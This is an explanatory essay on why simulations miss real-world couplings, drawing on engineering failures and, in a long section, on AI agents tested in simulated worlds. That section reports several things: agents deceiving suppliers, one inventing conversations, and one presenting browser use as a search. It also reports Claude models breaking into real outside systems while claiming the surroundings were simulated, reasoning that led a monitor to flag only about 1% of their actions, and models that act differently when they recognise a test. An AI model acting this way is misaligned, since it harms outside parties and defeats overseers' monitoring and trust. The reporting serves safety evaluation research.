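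Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected. Knight and Leveson quote their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that the task was too small and that the testing was inadequate. They believed that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of these was identical.

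Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They had used the 200 tests only to screen programs that the students had already tested. The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, and dictated algorithms and data structures, which would tend to make the programs more alike. Their most important point was that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A later NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, tested for independence and also rejected it.

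The reply is convincing on the statistics, but all these experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson had limited their original conclusion to the problem they studied. They never claimed that voting is useless. Groups of three of their programs failed on average on about 4 inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million.

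### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

The programmers did not need to communicate to make the same mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why. They imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion that would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is:

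E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two separately written programs will fail together more often than this.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of all programs fail on each of them, and no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If programs failed independently, the chance of two failing on the same input would be one in a million, but it is actually 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

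In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, every program handles the same 99% or so of inputs correctly, and at most a tenth of programs fail on the hardest inputs. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the voting system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but it takes seventeen. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

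If cold weather makes every pump more likely to fail, the pumps tend to fail together even though none of them affects the others. A simulator will reproduce this without any special rule if it makes each pump's failure rate depend on the simulated temperature, but not if it gives each pump its average failure rate, even if that average is accurate.

Programs written by AI also share failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents, in three programming languages. More than half of the programs never failed in a million tests, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs took the same shortcut, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains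 them. Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and less than 30% if all the programs came from one model.

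### Four couplings and how they came to light

Explorer 1, the first American satellite, went into orbit on 31 January 1958, spinning about its long axis. *The Explorer Rocket Research Program* (Robillard, 1958) describes how the engineers increased the spin from 550 to 750 revolutions per minute during the climb, so that it never matched a frequency at which the rocket naturally bends. They also fired pairs of motors while spinning them on the ground, and changed the nozzles slightly because the spin would have bent them outward.

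The missing coupling was between the satellite's spin and its antennas, four flexible whips that, according to NASA, the rotation itself held out. A perfectly rigid satellite can go on spinning about its long axis. But flexing antennas turn some of the energy of rotation into heat, while the angular momentum L stays the same. The energy of rotation is:

energy = L² / (2I)

The moment of inertia, I, is larger when more of the mass lies far from the axis of rotation. A satellite that loses energy without losing angular momentum must move towards a spin with a larger I, which for a long thin object means turning end over end. Explorer 1 was about 80 inches long and 6 inches wide. For a uniform cylinder of that shape, I is about 120 times larger for turning end over end than for spinning about the long axis, so the spin would fall from 750 revolutions per minute to about 6.

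Staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory noticed the unexpected motion on 1 February. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell already understood the physics, because he had tracked Sputnik and knew that galaxies settle into the same kind of rotation. Explorer 1 still returned useful data, but two of its successors failed to reach orbit because of other interactions. In Explorer 2, a plastic support broke under the combined loads of spin, acceleration and vibration. In Explorer 5, the discarded first stage was still producing a little thrust and hit the section ahead of it.

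NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the ground, and the software would then shut down the engines. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in 2000 that the legs probably triggered these sensors much earlier, when they sprang open about 1,500 metres up. The software stored the false signal and turned the engines off when it began to use the touchdown data, at a height of 40 metres. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

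Engineers knew that opening the legs could produce a brief false signal, but the requirements given to the software designers did not describe it. The software read the sensors from early in the descent, partly to keep the load on the processor steady, and this decision about computing time allowed a false signal from the legs to affect the engines. A ground test could have exposed the fault, but the sensors were wired incorrectly when the team tested the opening of the legs, and after correcting the wiring the team repeated only the touchdown part of the test. The board found the fault after the loss, but could call it only the most probable cause because the lander sent no data during its descent.

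London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed sideways by up to about 7 centimetres under the crowds. The designers at the engineering firm Arup had allowed for wind, the weight of a crowd and the up-and-down force of footsteps, but not for how people respond when a bridge moves slightly under them. They adjust their steps to keep their balance, and so push in time with the movement.

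Arup's later tests found that each walker pushed with a sideways force of about 300 newtons for every metre per second of the deck's sideways speed. Damping resists the movement with a force that is also proportional to speed. If k is the walkers' figure, c is the damping and N is the number of people, the sway grows when:

N × k > c

This is a simplification, since people near the middle of a span have more effect than those near its ends. The bridge hardly moves below the critical number, but the sway builds quickly just above it. On one span the critical number was around 160, so a trial with 100 people would have given almost no warning. Similar sway had occurred on other bridges, and Japanese researchers had published a study of one in 1993, but the design codes did not cover it. The bridge closed after two days and reopened in 2002 with dozens of dampers.

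On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights over a large area. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said that the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

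The cars were coupled because they relied on the same staff to answer their requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 2,400 an hour. Replies are quick at 2,000 requests an hour, but at 3,000 the queue grows by 600 every hour, and after two hours a new request waits for half an hour. Simulating one car at a dark junction could not show this, however accurately it represented the car. A simulation of the whole fleet and its staff could, if it included the loss of a third of the city's traffic lights. The incident shows that this coupling existed in the real service, but not what Waymo had simulated. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

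### What one omitted coupling does to the station

Suppose the station's simulator correctly gives a 1% chance of loss from everything it includes, but omits a coupling that would destroy the station once in 1,000 years on average. The real chance of loss over 50 years is:

1 − 0.99 × e^(−50/1,000) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.951 ≈ 5.8%

More simulation runs would not reveal an interaction that the model leaves out. The table shows how rare such an interaction would have to be before the owners could ignore it.

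| Average time between fatal events from the omitted coupling | Real chance of loss in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 40% |
| 1,000 years | 5.8% |
| 10,000 years | 1.5% |
| 100,000 years | 1.05% |

If the engineers improved the design until the simulated risk was 0.5%, they could tolerate omitted couplings that together caused a loss about once in 10,000 years. That is a demanding limit for couplings that nobody has identified. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts. If one pair in 20 had an unknown coupling, and each of these couplings caused a loss once in 10,000 years, they alone would give a loss probability of about 4.6% over 50 years.

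### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better engineering will never remove all such surprises from some systems. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex if parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Coupling is tight if there is little slack, the steps must follow a fixed order and trouble spreads quickly. Perrow's "coupling" describes a whole process rather than a single dependence between two parts. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are fairly simple. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom stops the others from working.

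Perrow put nuclear power plants among the systems with both properties. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Several small failures had combined, and the operators could not work out how in time. Perrow called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from the nature of the system. He also warned that backups and alarms can make matters worse by adding parts that interact.

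Other researchers disagreed with Perrow. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, and found organisations that ran hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and letting junior staff stop an operation. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) with a history of near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons. He thought this history supported Perrow, because a good safety record can owe a lot to luck. Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow's terms are too vague to measure and that his theory explains only a small class of accidents. Nancy Leveson and colleagues added in 2009 that Perrow treated all the plants in an industry alike, although designers can choose simpler interactions and more slack.

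Hopkins's objection matters most for the station. Its owners cannot work out whether their risk is 1% or 6% from a theory that treats an accident as inevitable but gives no estimate of how often it will happen. Perrow's two properties are still useful to designers, because they affect how many couplings the engineers are likely to miss and how much harm each can do. A battery that lasts three weeks without sunlight gives the station a lot of slack, but nobody will be on site to use it, so the control software would have to detect kinds of trouble its programmers had not foreseen.

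### How engineers look for missing couplings

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause or suffer harm. In one common method, failure modes and effects analysis, analysts consider how each part could fail and what would follow. This works well for single broken parts but is weak at finding harmful interactions between working parts. Nothing on the Millennium Bridge had broken, and Mars Polar Lander's software did what its designers had intended. In Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts start from control actions instead and identify when each would be dangerous. For the lander, they would have had to ask what could make the software turn off the engines too early, and they would still have needed someone who knew how the legs behaved.

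A direct search is feasible for a small system. The station's 20 parts make 380 pairs, counting each direction separately because the radio may affect the pump without the pump affecting the radio. Checking every pair for each of the five paths in the earlier table takes 1,900 questions, which a team could answer in a few weeks. A system of 1,000 parts would require about five million questions, and neither count includes couplings that involve three parts at once.

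Two teams working separately can also estimate how many couplings they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 30 and the other lists 25, with 15 on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it may have found about half of everything:

30 × 25 / 15 = 50

The teams have listed 40 different couplings, which suggests that ten are missing, assuming every coupling is equally easy to find. But Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about programmers also applies to analysts. If some couplings are obvious and others are obscure, both teams will list the obvious ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate will be too low. For the same reason, two independently built simulators will probably omit many of the same couplings.

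Testing the whole system has a great advantage over analysis because the real machine contains its own couplings, whether or not anyone has listed them. Engineers found the bending nozzles this way when they spun the Explorer rocket's motors. But a test reveals only the couplings that its conditions bring out. A two-year rehearsal would have about a 0.2% chance of showing a failure that happens once in 1,000 years. Slow effects can also take longer to appear than the test lasts. Hunt and Williams report in *Anomalous Attitude Motion of the Polar BEAR Satellite* that Polar BEAR, an American research satellite launched in November 1986, behaved normally for three months, then began to swing widely, tumbled and settled upside down. Whatever the cause, a two-month trial in orbit would have missed the problem.

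More testing does not necessarily find the mistakes that programs share. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The station's engineers would do better to look for small effects than to wait for failures. If the radio heats the pump's seal by three degrees every time it transmits, they can measure this with a thermometer on the first day, even if the seal would take centuries to fail on average. They could run the finished station with every part operating, record as many temperatures, currents and vibrations as possible, and compare them with the simulator's predictions. Any reading that changes when an apparently unrelated part switches on may point to a coupling missing from the simulator.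 They could also make conditions more extreme, for instance by transmitting continuously in the hottest weather. They are much more likely to find physical side effects and shared resources this way than a bad batch of rubber or a change in the ground under the mast.

### Why a long life creates new couplings

Even a list of couplings that was complete on the first day would become out of date. Insulation that keeps a power cable from disturbing a nearby sensor may crack in year 30, after which the cable can affect the sensor. If the cracked insulation allows a fatal event once in 1,000 years on average, the risk over the remaining 20 years is about 2%, twice the owners' limit for the whole mission. No test of a new station could reveal this coupling, because it does not exist yet.

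Ageing also makes spares less independent. Three pumps installed on the same day, with seals of the same age and material, may all be close to wearing out in year 45. A cold night that any of them would have survived in year 5 could then stop all three. A constant shared fraction, such as the 5% in the redundancy calculation, would overstate this risk at the start and understate it at the end. Using the pumps in turn spreads the wear, which helps each pump last longer but tends to bring their failures closer together. Using one heavily and saving another avoids this clustering, provided the idle pump does not seize from lack of use.

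Software updates can add couplings within seconds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability assume either perfect repairs or an average improvement, although one bad repair can do unlimited harm. An update that makes the radio transmit more often, for example, would also heat the pump's seal and use more of the ageing battery. After every update, the engineers should therefore repeat the search for couplings and then rerun the whole-station simulation. The search should come first because the simulator would contain only the couplings they knew about when they built it.

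The surroundings change as well. Over 50 years, snow may drift against the station and block a vent, birds may nest on a warm housing, or a new transmitter nearby may interfere with the radio. Waste repositories, which must last far longer, have already produced surprises of this sort. The people responsible for the station will change too. By year 40, the engineer who knew why nobody should run the heater and the radio together may have retired decades earlier, and a new operator may run both at once to save time.

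## AI agents tested in simulated worlds

Unlike a pump, a controller built on a language model may pick up signs that its surroundings are artificial and act differently because of them. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. It can work as an agent, choosing actions and using software tools with little supervision.

Even a statistically faithful simulator does not rule this out, because the agent may respond to something the simulator's makers never thought to check. For example, the station's simulated weather could be perfect while every message from the simulated head office reads as if another language model had written it.

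Suppose the simulator is otherwise perfect, and the agent's rate of harmful actions depends only on whether it treats its surroundings as fake or real. Call these rates h_fake and h_real. Let b_test be the share of test situations that it treats as fake, and b_use the share of real ones. Then:

simulated rate − real rate = (b_test − b_use) × (h_fake − h_real)

Suppose the station's controller skips a safety check on 0.1% of the cold nights it treats as simulated and 1% of those it treats as real. If it treats 99% of test nights and 5% of real nights as simulated, it would skip the check on about 0.11% of nights in simulation and about 0.96% in operation, nearly nine times the rate. The two rates would match if the controller could not tell tests from real use, or if it acted the same way on nights it treated as simulated and nights it treated as real.

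### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, tested whether agents could run a vending machine for months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours, and the model that lasted longest reached 222 simulated days, so simulated time passed very roughly 500 to 1,000 times as fast as real time.

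A language model writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. A formula simulates the customers, calculating sales from price, season, day of the week, weather and the variety of products, plus random noise.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. One person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, and every model failed badly in some runs. In one, Claude tried to stock products that had not arrived, announced that the business had closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 fee. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the agent's working memory filled up.

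In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Andon Labs tried the same kind of task in a real shop, a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff, who could message the agent |
| Suppliers | A language model | Andon Labs staff, though the agent did not know this |
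| Length | Up to 222 simulated days | About a month |
| Model | Several, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Result | The best model more than quadrupled its money on average | The shop lost money |

Many of the losses came from conversations that more runs of Vending-Bench would never have shown, because it simulates customers with a formula and they cannot bargain with the agent. Staff persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free goods. One asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal. Metal cubes then became popular, and the agent sold them for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

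Other failures had little to do with the customers. The agent told people to pay into an account that did not exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed that it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Results from Vending-Bench gave reason to expect this last kind of failure, since its agents had failed in similar ways.

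The shop did better in a second phase, with newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must research prices and delivery times before making an offer. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. However, the staff who were its customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

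The agent was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until someone mentioned that American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it offered a staff member a security job at less than the minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive.

Anthropic intended the chief executive, a second AI agent, to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, much like the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs.

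Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Simulation and reality are only loosely comparable here, since the models, tools and durations differed and few shops have customers this mischievous. But the comparison does show a specific omission in the simulation, and its makers have since added some of what was missing. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run now covers a simulated year.

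Scores have risen a great deal. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these average final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make $63,000 in the same simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer test of the same kind, notes that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeded. In this case, some of the money may have come from cheating, because all three of the newly tested models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. The models may have treated these suppliers as fictional, so it is hard to know whether they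 would deceive real ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate the failures that will appear at that scale, even if the small test produces none.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has some probability of producing a given harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every query in the test, take the ten highest values and extrapolate from those. Extreme value theory suggests a simple pattern for the highest values. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

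−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten highest values. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by the same factor, two thirds, each time n grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 would then have a probability above about 0.2% (an exponent of 2.67), and one in 100,000 would have one above about 1.7% (an exponent of 1.78). A behaviour that seemed negligible in the test would be quite likely to appear in a large release.

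The researchers checked forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries against the results of 10,000 to 90,000, and for one measure up to 500,000. Most of these tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For the most dangerous query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of just the extreme ones.

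The advantage was greater for the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen danger level, where the average error was a factor of about six or seven, against more than 2,000 for the simpler method. In a separate set of multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, the corresponding errors were factors of about 11 and 13,000.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for behaviour that never occurred in the test, but the station's owners still could not tell whether their risk was 1% or 10%. The tests also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue to billions of queries, which is at least six orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000. They drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so their results do not cover a model that recognises a test and behaves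 better in it.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has tried to make the test resemble real use as closely as possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which OpenAI published in June 2026:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
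2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, made before the team looked at the real figures. The team also applied the method retrospectively to earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

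Replaying was better than a standard set of difficult test questions at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the kinds whose rates changed by at least half, replaying got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the test questions in 7. But it was hard to do better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replaying was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no more accurate on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds that changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

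Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by the replay system from errors caused by changes in what users asked. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay system. The replay system was the main cause of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. It ran the model slightly differently from the real service, a discrepancy OpenAI says it has since corrected.

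Replaying cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method also tests one reply at a time, so it gives little evidence about an agent that makes a long series of decisions, each depending on the last.

### How often models recognise a test

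The same OpenAI study measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. In one measurement, a separate copy of the model read a whole conversation and classified it as a test or real use. In the others, a monitor checked the model's written reasoning for spontaneous remarks about being tested.

| Material | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
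|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 identified the ordinary tests almost perfectly, often from obvious clues such as exam-style wording. Many of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

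For replayed conversations, b_test and b_use are nearly equal, so recognition should cause little error even if it strongly affects conduct. But these are averages, and a model might still notice the difference in the few conversations where a serious failure is possible. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2, and they may be better at recognizing a test.

A test is harder to disguise when the agent uses tools, because the tools have to respond convincingly. OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work, using a language model to invent the tools' responses. A second model then had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time when the simulation was basic. This rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing, when the simulation could draw on the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of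 past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The station's controller would be even harder to fool, because it would have 50 simulated years to notice something odd.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had a configuration error that left them connected. The seven runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. (A separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute was different, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.)

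In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet.

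At first, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup and thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier part of the session, the copies were much more likely to identify it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task.

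Researchers also restarted the models from points in the original sessions with altered evidence, a fairly direct test of whether a model's beliefs affect its actions. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise. It continued to interact with the company's system in about 69% of restarts, and in 67% when researchers added more evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were read-only. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Permission therefore affected this model's behaviour much more than whether the target was real.

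Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. These rates are probably too high for ordinary use, because the program running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The results also don't show that the models would behave well in the real world, since Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated during the real incident. A model may say this because it is already looking for a way to justify continuing.

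This reasoning can also mislead safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident because it accepted the model's explanations that nothing real was at stake. Without the explanations, it flagged about half. Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem too, because none combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

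Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. The station's controller would have a similar reason. If its makers ran 298 full simulated lives and then installed it at the real site, only one of the 299 stations it had ever run would be real. A controller that could not tell them apart would have good reason to think the real station was probably another test. So besides making the simulator more realistic, the makers would need a controller that takes the same care in both cases. They could check this by stopping simulated runs at dangerous moments, changing the evidence about whether the station is real, and comparing what the controller does next. But a controller that ignored the new evidence, as Mythos 5 often did, would appear to pass.

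## How warheads, waste repositories and vehicles are assessed by simulation

Three fields already base major decisions on simulation. American weapons laboratories assess nuclear warheads without exploding them, waste agencies forecast how buried radioactive material will behave for up to a million years, and makers of automated cars submit simulated drives to regulators. All three also use other evidence, which is often the reason to believe the simulations.

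### How the United States assesses warheads without exploding them

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, when a moratorium on testing began. Every year, the directors of its three weapons laboratories must tell the energy secretary whether the warheads are safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing. Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to organise much of this judgement, according to a 2009 National Academies review.

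The method divides an explosion into stages and defines a performance gate for each, a range within which some quantity must fall for the next stage to work. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review by the government's scientific advisory group JASON, compares a gate to ignition in a petrol engine. If the spark is too weak, the fuel does not burn, but once it is strong enough, extra energy makes almost no difference. Engineers call the sudden drop in performance a cliff, and they want to know how far the design is from it.

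The station's pump can serve as an invented example. Suppose its motor needs 20 volts to start, and the battery should supply 26 volts on the coldest night. The supply could be 1.5 volts lower than expected, and the motor could need 0.5 volts more. The margin M is the distance from the threshold, and U is the total uncertainty:

M = 26 − 20 = 6 volts

U = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 volts

M/U = 3

A ratio above 1 means that the pump starts even if both errors go the wrong way. But the chance of failure depends on what U stands for:

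| Meaning of U | Chance that the pump does not start when M/U = 3 |
|---|---|
| An absolute limit on the error | 0 |
| Two standard deviations of a normal distribution | 1 in a billion |
| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | 0.13% |
| The scale of a Lorentzian distribution, which has very heavy tails | 10% |

The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* reports that the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. M also had two definitions. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before dividing, which would give the same pump a ratio of 2.

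### What the reviewers approved and criticised

Both reviews of the method were favourable. Eardley and colleagues called it unfinished but highly promising, and found that M/U was between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes the laboratories had studied. In one weapon the ratio for a component was too low, and the laboratory planned a design change that would raise it, with a small drawback for another part. The National Academies added that tracking M/U over time shows when an ageing part, such as a gas bottle inside the warhead, needs replacing.

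Their main criticism was that the list of gates was incomplete. In 2005 JASON said the laboratories urgently needed to identify every failure mode, and in 2009 the National Academies found that they had still not finished. A ratio of 10 at every listed gate does not protect against failure at an unlisted one. Eardley and colleagues admitted this, but they did not want "unknown unknowns" to stall the work, because they thought weapon designers already understood nearly everything about their designs, at least qualitatively.

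The same review suggests checking such confidence by counting how often the experts were wrong when they could still test. From informal conversations at the laboratories, Eardley and colleagues guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American tests, or 2%, had surprised the people who planned them. They proposed that an independent historian make a proper count. The figure may be too high for today's warheads, since some tests deliberately explored uncertain designs and the laboratories have analysed the current weapons more thoroughly. In JASON's view, a 2% chance of an unpleasant surprise would be acceptable for a warhead, but it is twice the total risk that the station's owners accept.

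The gates also affect each other. A stage that barely passes may leave less margin for the next one, so the National Academies wanted the laboratories to carry uncertainties through the whole sequence. At the station, a pump that starts slowly in the cold would draw more charge and leave less for the heater, although each might pass on its own.

The National Academies' more basic objection was that the laboratories calculated U mostly by varying the inputs of their codes and measuring how the outputs changed. This method assumes that an imperfect code can calculate its own sensitivities well. It also leaves out errors from physical effects that the code represents crudely or not at all, and from calculating on too coarse a grid. Varying more of the uncertain inputs would almost certainly have widened the results, so the reported spread depended partly on which inputs the analysts chose.

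Experts have to fill these gaps by choosing the ranges and deciding when a ratio is good enough. The National Academies expected this reliance on judgement to continue, and worried that the number of experienced designers would decline. The United States has not carried out a full nuclear test since 1992, so designers who began work after that have never seen one contradict a prediction.

The National Academies also asked the laboratories to separate random variation from lack of knowledge when they report their judgements. A "90%" rating could mean that nine in ten devices work, in which case using two gives a 99% chance that at least one works. If it means the experts are 90% sure that the whole design works, using two still gives a 90% chance, because a design flaw would affect both devices.

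### Old tests and new experiments

The warhead codes are believable mainly because designers adjust them to match past nuclear tests and check parts of the physics with new experiments that involve no nuclear explosion. According to the National Academies, comparison with experiment is the only connection between a simulation and reality.

At the time of the review, the codes contained four "knobs", adjustable numbers that stood in for processes nobody understood in detail. Together, these processes were the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. Designers set the knobs so that the output matched test results, so a knob fitted to one design may be wrong for another, much as the ageing constant fitted to ten years of battery data may be wrong in year 40.

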